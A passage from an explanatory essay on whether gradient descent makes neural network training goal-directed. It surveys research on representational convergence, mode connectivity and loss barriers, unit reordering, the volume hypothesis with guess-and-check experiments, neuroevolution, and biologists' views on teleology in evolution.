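Defenders can point out that nobody specified the final form of a sea urchin either, yet biologists readily describe its development as goal-directed. The shared representation could also be a means of reducing many different losses, and a means can itself be a goal, just as travellers to different cities may all intend to reach the same airport on the way. On McShea's theory, the regularities in the data could act as the external field that steers networks from very different starting points toward the same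 representation.

An experiment on world models, which predict how an environment will change, gives this some support. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design on the outputs of different fixed vision networks. In most of the environments, several predictors shared more neighbours with a reference predictor after ten passes through the data. The predictor that used an older ResNet remained dissimilar. It was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it may not have been capable enough for the hypothesis to apply.

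Sceptics can answer that a common cause is enough to explain the convergence. Two thermometers in one room agree although neither is aiming at the other's reading. Most of these models learned from photographs and sentences produced by people, and most are transformers. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human abilities, which could make the systems alike for reasons that have little to do with reality.

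A stronger objection is that gradient descent corrects only errors in the loss, whereas a torpedo's steering corrects drift from its course. The two versions of the adding network had no neighbours in common, but both had zero loss, so plain gradient descent would leave both unchanged. Weight decay would change them, but only because engineers had added a penalty on large weights.

Shi and colleagues reach a related result for a small theoretical model. With enough data, two learners with different contrastive losses agree on the order of the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves, because each loss converts the same underlying relation into distances differently. Several of the theory's predictions failed for ordinary networks that don't meet its assumptions, so the theory is at most a guide to them.

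The comparison with travellers therefore holds only in part. Someone who misses the airport will turn back because the rest of the journey depends on it. Similarly, a shared structure could be a goal in a derived sense if losing it would raise each network's loss. That is plausible for broad categories such as cats and ships, which many tasks require, but much less plausible for the exact distance between two photographs of cats. Finding out which parts of the shared structure training would restore would require disturbing them partway through a run, which none of these studies did.

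## Whether different runs end in one connected region

Runs from different seeds finish far apart in weight space, so comparing their weights one by one reveals little. Researchers instead ask whether two trained networks are mode connected, meaning that some path through weight space joins them and the loss stays low all along it.

### Loss barriers

The simplest path is a straight line. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier between networks with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ as

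*B* = max<sub>*α*</sub> [ *L*(*αθ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ*₂) − *αL*(*θ*₁) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*₂) ]

where *L* is the loss and *α* runs from 0 to 1. At *α* = ½, the first term is the loss of a network whose weights are the average of the other two. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had instead subtracted the plain average of the values at the two ends. The two versions differ only if the ends are unequal. If the loss rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 along the line, the newer version gives a barrier of 0 and the older one a barrier of 0.1. Networks with a barrier near zero are linearly connected.

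In the network that computes *abx* and should double its input, the runs that ended at (1.41, 1.41) and (3.03, 0.66) have a loss barrier of 0.09 on the straight line between them, because the average of their weights gives 2.30 instead of 2 for the input 1. A curved path avoids the barrier, since every pair of weights with *ab* = 2 has zero loss and these pairs form a curve that passes through both end points. The run that ended at (−1.41, −1.41) is on a separate branch of the curve. Any path from there to the other two crosses a point where *a* is zero and the loss is 4.

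### Curved paths between trained networks

In 2018, two groups independently found that curved low-loss paths usually join large networks trained from different starts. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers. On the straight line between two networks of the VGG-16 design, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. They then searched for a path of two straight segments that meet at a bend:

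1. Place the bend halfway between the two networks.
2. Pick a random point on the path and compute the slope of the training loss there.
3. Move the bend slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, keeping both ends fixed.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times.

The resulting paths had nearly constant training loss and test error. Two searches between the same pair of networks found different paths, with bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

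Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, placed a chain of networks between the two trained networks. They moved each network in the chain downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it couldn't slide along to one of the ends. Where the loss between neighbouring networks was still high, they added more. The table gives some of their results, including two for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

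| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends (%) | Highest test error on the path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3 | 32.4 |

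"Essentially no barriers" fairly describes the second row, since an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the loss rises sevenfold along the path. An ordinary run of that network first gets below the path's highest loss after 71 of its 136 epochs, so the worst network on the path fits the data about as well as one halfway through training.

Draxler and colleagues suggest that such paths exist because large networks have units to spare. Suppose the *abx* network gets a second hidden unit, so that it outputs (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)*x*. Let

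*a*₁ = *b*₁ = √2 cos *t* and *a*₂ = *b*₂ = √2 sin *t*

The output is then 2*x* for every *t*, because cos² *t* + sin² *t* = 1. As *t* goes from 0 to π, the first unit moves from (1.41, 1.41) to (−1.41, −1.41). When the first unit reaches zero, the second supplies the whole output. Half a circle of solutions therefore joins two solutions that were on separate branches in the one-unit network.

Later, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multidimensional low-loss regions connecting many independently trained networks. These results do not mean that gradient descent would carry one network to another. A path with constant loss has no slope along it to follow, so the researchers had to search for the paths separately.

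### Reordering the units

Part of the barrier on a straight line can come from the arbitrary order of the hidden units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so two of them are enough to compute the absolute value:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Two networks can compute this with their units in opposite orders.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for *x* = 3 |
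|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Second | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average after swapping the second network's units | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |

Averaging the two networks' weights without the swap gives a network that outputs 0 for every input, even though the two networks compute exactly the same function. After the swap, their weights are identical, so there is no barrier.

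Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the layers are wide enough, one can reorder the units of nearly every network that SGD finds so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They proved this only for untrained networks with one hidden layer.

Trained networks had far too many possible unit orders to try, so they tested the idea indirectly. If runs differ only in the order of their units, the barrier between two runs should be about as high as the barrier between one trained network and a shuffled copy of itself. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar. This is weak evidence for deep networks, because their barriers were high at every width tested, and averaging mismatched units would ruin a network whether or not the two runs had learned the same thing.

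Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture more directly by searching for the right order of units. Their fastest method, weight matching, multiplies each weight in one network by the corresponding weight in the other and chooses the order that makes the sum of these products largest. For the two absolute-value networks, the original order gives −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 and the swapped order gives 4. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it, and no efficient algorithm is known for finding the best overall order, so weight matching improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching units by their activity on the training data, and adjusting the order to lower the average network's loss directly. This last method worked slightly better than the others but was the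 slowest.

Their success depended on the task and the width of the network:

- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier.
- On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it only for networks much wider than usual. ResNet-20 needed 32 times its normal width, which means about a thousand times as many weights.
- On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.
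- Early in training, they found no order that connected the networks.

A failed search doesn't refute the conjecture, since a better order may exist. By the researchers' count, a ResNet-50 has about 10<sup>55,109</sup> equivalent orders, and they concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for wide networks. But they showed that it can't hold for every solution that fits the data by constructing some that no reordering connects. Linear connectivity therefore depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

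Even if every pair of networks could be connected by reordering their neurons, that would not establish a single shared region. Networks B and C could each be reordered to connect with A and still have a barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates the weak form of the claim, in which the right ordering of a network's neurons may depend on which other network it is compared with, from stronger forms.

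*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear networks of any depth with square, invertible weight matrices, zero-loss paths join all solutions once hidden units can be reordered. Reordering is needed even with two layers. Zero loss then requires *W*₂*W*₁ to equal a fixed invertible matrix, so *W*₁ must be invertible and its determinant can't be zero. The determinant therefore can't change sign along a zero-loss path, and the solutions form two separate pieces, like the two branches of *ab* = 2. Swapping two hidden units changes the determinant's sign, which moves the network from one piece to the other.

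### Width, experts and optimizers

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks connect without any reordering of their units. Researchers had assumed that width helps because it offers more orders to choose from. When the team averaged pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the normal width, trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points with the units in their original order and by 5.1 points after weight matching. The barrier in loss also nearly vanished, provided they multiplied the averaged network's outputs by a suitable constant.

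A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks have four ReLU units each. The first uses only units 1 and 2, to compute *f*(*x*), and the second uses only units 3 and 4, to compute *g*(*x*). All their other weights are zero. Averaging halves every input weight and every output weight, so the new network outputs

(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)) / 4

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest, so the averaged network gives the same answers as an ensemble of the two. Ito and colleagues found that this holds approximately for very wide networks, because each network's weights hardly respond to the other's activity. The effect depended on the training settings and disappeared when they weakened the weight decay.

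A missing barrier therefore doesn't show that two runs reached the same end. The two absolute-value networks have no barrier after reordering because they are the same network. Very wide networks can have none because the averaged network is wide enough to hold both, even if *f* and *g* differ. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, used this deliberately, and reduced the width required by looking for the order that minimizes interference between two networks. They could then add together the weights of one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on pictures of clothing, and the result behaved much like an ensemble of both.

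Widening a network doesn't always lower the loss barrier between runs. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier first rises with width and then falls, peaking at about the size needed to fit the training data. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* reports that in two-layer networks, the barrier left after reordering neurons falls, rises and then falls again as width increases.

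Other work has extended the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) identify two changes that leave the output the same, which are reordering the experts and adding the same amount to every expert's gate score. Gate scores of 2 and 1, for example, give two experts shares of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. After matching up the experts, Tran and colleagues found linear connections between independently trained models in a wide range of settings.

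Researchers can instead make the units distinguishable from the start, for instance by fixing some of their weights at the same values in every run. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this sometimes fails to put the same feature on the same unit each time. A unit that receives no input from one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels, so the units may still be interchangeable on real data. The outcome depends on how large a unit's weights must be to compute a given feature. If one unit can compute it with much smaller weights than the others, weight decay favours that unit in every run, and researchers may then be able to average the networks without matching their units first.

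The optimizer also affects where runs end. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that limits the weights differently. They proved that, for wide enough two-layer networks, the solutions within each optimizer's limits form one connected set. In a small network they constructed, AdamW and Muon reached zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. When they trained the language model GPT-2 with each optimizer, low-loss curved paths connected the resulting models, even across optimizers, but the loss rose substantially along the straight lines between them.

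### Disturbing a run midway

Starting two runs from different seeds tests plasticity. To test persistence, researchers can disturb a run partway through by copying the network and training the copies differently. Frankle and colleagues trained image classifiers up to step *k*, made two copies, and finished training them on different data orders with different random changes to the photographs. They counted the copies as connected if error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between their weights.

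| Network | Data | Copies stay connected if made from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at the start of training, error halfway along the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except LeNet, even though the copies had identical starting weights. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length training run after each copy and got indistinguishable results, so the pattern isn't explained by later copies having less time to drift apart. The ImageNet figures use test error. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they examined.

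Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller disturbance in *The Butterfly Effect*. They slightly changed the weights of one copy, then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at initialization produced a large barrier by the end of training. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

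Weight matching did not lower these barriers. The copies had started with their units in the same order, and Kwok and colleagues doubt that a better matching method would help. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions, which fits Jordan's finding that changing one bit of the starting weights alters as many individual answers as changing the seed.

The disturbed copies still reached similar accuracy. A run disturbed early therefore recovers its loss but ends in a different region, while a run disturbed later returns to the region it was already heading for. This later persistence doesn't show that training has a fixed target, because the seed and the first few per cent of training determine the region. The region therefore doesn't meet the requirement in Lee and McShea's measures that a goal be independent of the run.

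The training recipe also affects this sensitivity. Larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a slower increase in step size at the start all made runs more stable, though the best combination Kwok and colleagues tried did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at initialization. Adam and weight decay made runs less stable, although Das and colleagues had found that both greatly reduced the effect of the starting weights' scale on accuracy. A recipe can therefore make runs more similar in accuracy while making it easier for a small disturbance to send them to different regions.

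Pretrained networks are usually much harder to divert during fine-tuning, but more pretraining doesn't always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the longest-trained model had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo, a larger language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

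### Connected networks that disagree

Two networks can be linearly connected and still follow different rules. In Hubinger's example of coloured shapes, the colour and shape of every training figure indicate the same class. Suppose a model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the colour and *x*₂ is the shape, each coded as 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The weights (1, 0) sort by colour and the weights (0, 1) sort by shape. Every point on the line between them has *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, so it fits the training data perfectly and the barrier is zero. But for a figure with the first class's colour and the second class's shape, the colour model outputs 1, the shape model outputs −1, and the model halfway between outputs 0.

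Large networks on the same low-loss path can also make different predictions. Draxler and colleagues found that no two of their ResNets or DenseNets had more than 70% of their misclassified photographs in common. Garipov and colleagues combined the network at one end of a path with others along it. An ensemble of that network and the one 40% of the way to the other end was already as accurate as an ensemble of the two independently trained networks at the ends, which suggests that the predictions had changed a great deal by that point.

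As in linear regression, the training data constrain only some directions in a large network's weight space. Small weight changes in the other directions hardly affect the network's outputs on the training data but can change its outputs on other inputs. If all low-loss networks form one connected set, as Draxler and colleagues conjecture, then saying that a run ended in this set means only that its loss is low.

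Barriers are easier to interpret when the networks began as copies of one pretrained model, because their units start in the same order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) studied fine-tuned language models of this kind and found that barriers separated the bag-of-words models from those that relied on syntax. The study suggests that this split could explain why McCoy and colleagues' BERT models varied so widely on HANS, though how consistently such regions match strategies on other tasks remains open. If each linearly connected region counts as one endpoint, these runs reached more than one, even though they started from the same pretrained weights.

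## Whether gradient descent is what causes the convergence

The third premise of the argument is that gradient descent makes runs from different seeds converge. A rival explanation is that most weight settings that fit the data compute similar functions. Almost any search that reached low loss would then find a similar network, and gradient descent would explain only why the runs reached low loss. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, because it appeals to the volume of weight space that each kind of solution fills. They test it by replacing gradient descent with a much cruder search, such as drawing weights at random until a network fits the data.

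### A small target or a large one

Let *T* be some kind of solution, such as the networks that generalize in a particular way. The chance that a run ends in *T* with low loss is

*P*(low loss) × *P*(*T* | low loss)

Gradient descent could raise either factor. One can test whether it raises *P*(*T* | low loss) by comparing it with a blind draw, which picks a setting at random from all those with low loss.

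Suppose *T* fills 90% of the low-loss set. Then 90% of random draws from the set land in *T*, so if 90% of training runs also end there, that isn't evidence that anything guided them. But if *T* fills only 1% of the set and 90% of runs still end in it, something about training favours *T* by a factor of 90. The runs agree with each other equally often in both cases, so comparing seeds can't tell the two cases apart.

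A network small enough to count by hand shows how one function can fill most of the low-loss set. It has two hidden ReLU units, each with an input weight *a* and an output weight *b*, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The output is

*b*₁ReLU(*a*₁*x*) + *b*₂ReLU(*a*₂*x*)

The only training example has input 1 and target 1. Of the 81 possible settings, 14 fit it.

| Function | Number of settings | Answer to the input −1 |
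|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*x*) | 10 | 0 |
| Absolute value of *x* | 2 | 1 |
| *x* itself | 2 | −1 |

ReLU(*x*) needs only one working unit. The other unit contributes nothing if either of its weights is 0, which can happen in five ways. The absolute value and *x* itself need both units, so they leave no weight free. Choosing one of the 14 settings at random therefore gives the answer 0 to the new input 71% of the time, although the training example doesn't determine that answer.

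### Drawing weights until they fit

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave an early hint that the choice of optimizer might matter little. The researchers trained one image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't follow the gradient. Every version generalized far better than a linear model.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and replaced the search with random guessing. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight of a network uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with two classes of photographs or handwritten digits and between 2 and 32 training images. The network had over 10,000 weights, so it could have fitted the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test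 images. The guessed networks nevertheless did well on the test images, with accuracy close to that of SGD-trained networks at the same loss.

The condition "at the same loss" matters. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number changes this kind of network's loss but not the class it predicts, so Chiang and colleagues first normalized the weights and then compared only networks within the same narrow band of loss. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bands, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss.

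In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argued that the experiment had also handicapped SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for such a network, so its outputs are large too. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes and SGD stops improving the network. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, producing 2,000 networks with each method.

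| Method | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8 |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD from a conventional initialization | 96.3 |

The scale of the starting weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change which class the network predicts. A poor starting scale had hidden SGD's advantage over guess and check.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Wider networks did better under SGD, but guess and check gained little or nothing from width. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or the same under SGD. They concluded that width helps because of SGD and depth hurts because of the architecture, at least with so few training images.

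In another experiment, SGD started from networks found by guess and check, which already classified every training image correctly. SGD improved nearly all of them, and the results were about the same as from an ordinary random start. This is good evidence that SGD guides networks towards a small target, because these networks already fitted the data and SGD moved them to an unusually good part of the set that does. It could do so because the classification loss, as in logistic regression, still has a slope when every answer is correct.

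The obvious objection to all these experiments is that they are small. A network that answered at random would get *n* two-class images right with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 images. With ten classes and 600 images, it would be one in 10<sup>600</sup>. Real networks don't answer at random, so their odds are better, but the number of guesses needed still rises exponentially with the number of images.

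### How often each function turns up

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found a way to use more data. They used SGD to train a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping when each network fitted the 10,000 training images. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers to 100 test images, which allows 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, different functions. They then counted how often each function appeared.

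Mingard and colleagues estimated the result of drawing weights at random until they fitted 10,000 images, since doing this directly would have been infeasible. They drew a million functions from a Gaussian process that describes randomly drawn networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

The two methods favoured the same functions. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results, and their frequencies under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Agreement was similar but often looser with other optimizers, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

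Mingard and colleagues also tested the tangent-kernel formula, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Even with ten million draws, the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Random sampling therefore predicted the results of SGD better than an idealized theory of gradient descent did. They suspect that the formula did worse because it assumes infinitely small steps.

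These figures make the agreement look more surprising than it is. On average, the networks got fewer than two of the 100 images wrong. Each image had its own error rate, and errors on different images were nearly independent, much as Jordan found for runs from different seeds. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will produce similar lists of functions. The experiment shows that SGD and random sampling tend to misclassify the same images. It doesn't test new kinds of input, where runs differ most.

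### What happens with more data

The results still seemed to conflict. Random drawing did much worse than SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) found that the most common kind of low-loss network generally did better than the ones SGD produced, especially when the networks were narrow. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference.

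To make counting possible, they used networks whose weights were all −1 or 1. Their smallest had 75,958 weights, which allows about 10<sup>22,866</sup> settings. They estimated how many of the settings that fitted the training data had each level of test accuracy:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Measure the accuracy of the new network on the training and test images.
3. Move to it if its combination of accuracies seems rarer than the current one. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimated counts.
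4. Raise the estimated count for wherever the walk now is, and repeat.

If the estimates are right, the walk visits common and rare accuracies equally often. The longest walk took 645 hours. The table gives the accuracies for the smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Blind draw" means the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit.

| Training images | Digits, blind draw (%) | Digits, gradient descent (%) | Clothing, blind draw (%) | Clothing, gradient descent (%) |
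|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap shrank from about 30 points to 13.5 for the digits, and from 27 to 9 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues found the same general trend for a wider and a deeper network, though the deeper network's gap on digits grew again between 300 and 600 images. They concluded that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as data increase.

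The results for digits support this conclusion less well when error rates are compared. With 30 images, a blind draw made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. For clothing, though, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The study also compares only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two methods give the same answers.

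Theory can reach sizes that counting can't. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data within a small tolerance, in a network of width *W* and depth *D*. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, they prove that with high probability the share of new inputs the large network gets wrong is at most about

*wdWD* / *n*

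where *n* is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and an explanation 20 units wide and 3 layers deep, *wdWD* is 600,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. The reason is the same as in the network with 81 settings. A small solution leaves most of a large network's weights with some freedom, so a great many settings compute nearly the same function.

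This would produce convergence without any search. If two blindly drawn networks are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs, they can differ on at most about 4%. But the theorem covers only new inputs that resemble the training data, and it gives no guarantee if every network that explains the data is large.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check generalizes worse than gradient descent in matrix factorization, where a model has to recover a table of numbers as a product of smaller or simpler tables. Guess and check generalizes worse there as width increases. Adding a third hidden unit to the network with 81 settings hurts it too, reducing the share of fitting settings that compute ReLU(*x*) from 71% to 56%. Greater depth helps guess and check in matrix factorization but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, so no simple rule about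 size seems to hold for every kind of network.

### Finding low loss at all

However the dispute about *P*(*T* | low loss) turns out, random drawing can't replace gradient descent in a large network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance of drawing a trained Pythia model with 31 million weights from the distribution of its starting weights. They counted a draw as a success if its weights were in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay almost identical. The chance was about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, whereas gradient descent finds such a model in an ordinary training run. Their method tends to underestimate such chances, and other regions may contain equally good models, but it is hard to imagine a correction large enough to make random drawing practical.

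Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the optimizer lowers the loss, while the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space. If the optimizer's chance of ending in a low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's size, it will usually find a simple function. They doubt that real training follows these proportions exactly. It can't do so in every training recipe, because Das and colleagues found recipes in which the scale of the starting weights strongly affected test accuracy, even though all the networks fitted the training photographs.

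The architecture's contribution is also difficult to separate from that of the starting weights. If researchers search for starting weights that suit a family of problems, instead of drawing them at random, the performance differences between common architectures shrink or even disappear. Some of what looks like a preference built into an architecture may therefore come from the usual way of initializing it. Even with such starting weights, all the architectures generalize poorly to problems very different from those used in the search.

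Once gradient descent has done most of its work, random search becomes surprisingly effective. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often it raised the score on a task by at least some margin *m*:

*δ*(*m*) = *P*( score(*θ* + *ε*) ≥ score(*θ*) + *m* )

Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of pretrained networks. The chance that this improved performance on a task increased with model size, from half a billion to 32 billion weights. They then tried thousands of random changes, kept the 50 best networks, and chose each answer by a vote among them. On mathematics, programming and other tasks, this mostly matched or beat standard methods for further training, including two kinds of reinforcement learning, with the same amount of training computation. Some of the gain came from the voting, and some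 from better formatting of answers.

Large pretrained models thus seem to have many improved versions nearby in weight space. If two fine-tuning runs from the same model reach similar scores, gradient descent may have contributed little to that similarity beyond producing the shared starting point. However, the random changes that helped most on one task often made the model worse at others, so the set of improved versions is large only if improvement means a higher score on a single task.

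In a small network that had to continue simple curves, the same kind of random noise helped only after pretraining on a variety of curves. When the curves were too similar, the neighbouring networks all behaved much alike, so the diversity of the training data also matters.

### Mutation and selection on networks

Mutation with selection lies between gradient descent and blind drawing. In the simplest version, a program adds a small random change to all the weights and keeps it only if the loss falls. The program never calculates a slope, but *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) showed that with small mutations, this search behaves on average like gradient descent with noise.

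One can derive the average step directly. Let the change to each weight be an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and let *g* be the gradient. If *σ* is small, the loss falls whenever the change points even slightly downhill. Changes at right angles to the gradient are as likely in one direction as in the other, so they cancel out on average. What remains is

average change = −(*σ* / √(2π)) *g* / ‖*g*‖

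The average change from mutation points in the same direction as a gradient step. When both weights are 1 in the two-weight network that learns to double its input, mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01 raise each weight by about 0.003 on average, and gradient descent also raises both by equal amounts.

Training by mutation differs from gradient descent mainly in speed. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation is 1,000*σ* long but moves the network only 0.4*σ* downhill on average, so it would take about 2,500 attempts to match one gradient step of the same length. Individual runs also wander sideways far more than gradient descent does.

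Blind variation, combined with a test of whether the loss has fallen, can follow the same average course as gradient descent if the loss stays fixed and the mutations are small. Calculating the gradient is therefore not what makes a search plastic. Whether living populations meet similar conditions is a separate question.

Mutation and selection don't always lead to the same kind of network as gradient descent, even when the outputs match. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose images they liked, and the site bred new images by mutating the small networks that drew them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these networks with networks trained by SGD to draw the same images. The outputs were practically identical, but the internal organization was very different. Changing one weight in a bred network often altered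 a single meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open. In the SGD networks, a similar change tended to distort unrelated parts of the image at once.

This is a problem for the view that any search reaching low loss would end up with the same representation. But the bred networks differed from the SGD-trained ones in more than how their weights changed. They started small and grew over many generations, and the visitors weren't trying to reach a particular final image, whereas the SGD networks were trained to copy a fixed picture from the beginning. Either difference could have affected the internal organization. A fairer comparison would use SGD to train networks on the same succession of images that the visitors chose.

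## Whether evolution lacks this plasticity

Mutation and selection can follow the same average course as gradient descent when simulated on a computer with a fixed loss. The fourth premise, though, is that living populations don't reach the same end from different starting points. Most biologists would go further and deny that evolution has an end to reach.

### Why biologists say that evolution has no goal

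Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, sets out the usual position that Darwinism requires us to reject the idea that evolution itself is goal-directed, but that the organisms it produces can still have goals. For example, a salmon has a goal when it swims back to the stream where it hatched.

On Mayr's account, a goal-directed process needs a program that encodes its goal before it starts. By that standard, salmon qualify because they inherit such a program, but their evolution does not, because nothing encodes in advance what their descendants will become. Selection favours whatever reproduces best in present conditions, and mutations arise whether or not they will be useful.

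Evolution's lack of foresight doesn't distinguish it from gradient descent, which also lacks foresight because it uses only the slope at the current weights. Evolution's lack of a program might distinguish them, since an engineer writes the loss into the training code. But that is a difference in how the two processes work, and the fourth premise is about the outcomes they reach.

### McShea's case against the contrast

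McShea, who helped to devise the measures of persistence and plasticity, has argued since 2012 that evolution is goal-directed. In his view, a lineage is steered by an "ecological field", which consists of all the physical conditions that affect survival and reproduction, such as predators, food and wind. Duke University's *Teleology*, a summary of McShea's theory, adds that a goal-directed entity needs some freedom to wander, because one that never strayed would have no errors to correct. Random variation causes a lineage to wander.

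One of McShea's examples is a bird on Aldabra, an island in the Seychelles. White-throated rails from Madagascar settled there more than 130,000 years ago and evolved to be flightless, probably because the island had no predators. The sea later covered the island and the birds died out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again and also became flightless. For McShea, such convergence is plasticity and persistence, since lineages reach the same outcome from separate starts and despite variation that could have led them elsewhere. But the same species arrived both times, so the starts weren't very different. They were more like those of two training runs with different random seeds than those of torpedoes launched from opposite sides of a ship.

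McShea extends the claim to most of the large-scale trends that biologists have proposed, such as increases in body size. Researchers have documented only a few of these trends, so the claim is that they were goal-directed if they happened and physical fields caused them. They need not have been inevitable, since a goal-directed process can fail. They also need not have led to one specific outcome, since a trend towards intelligence could produce minds like an octopus's or like ours.

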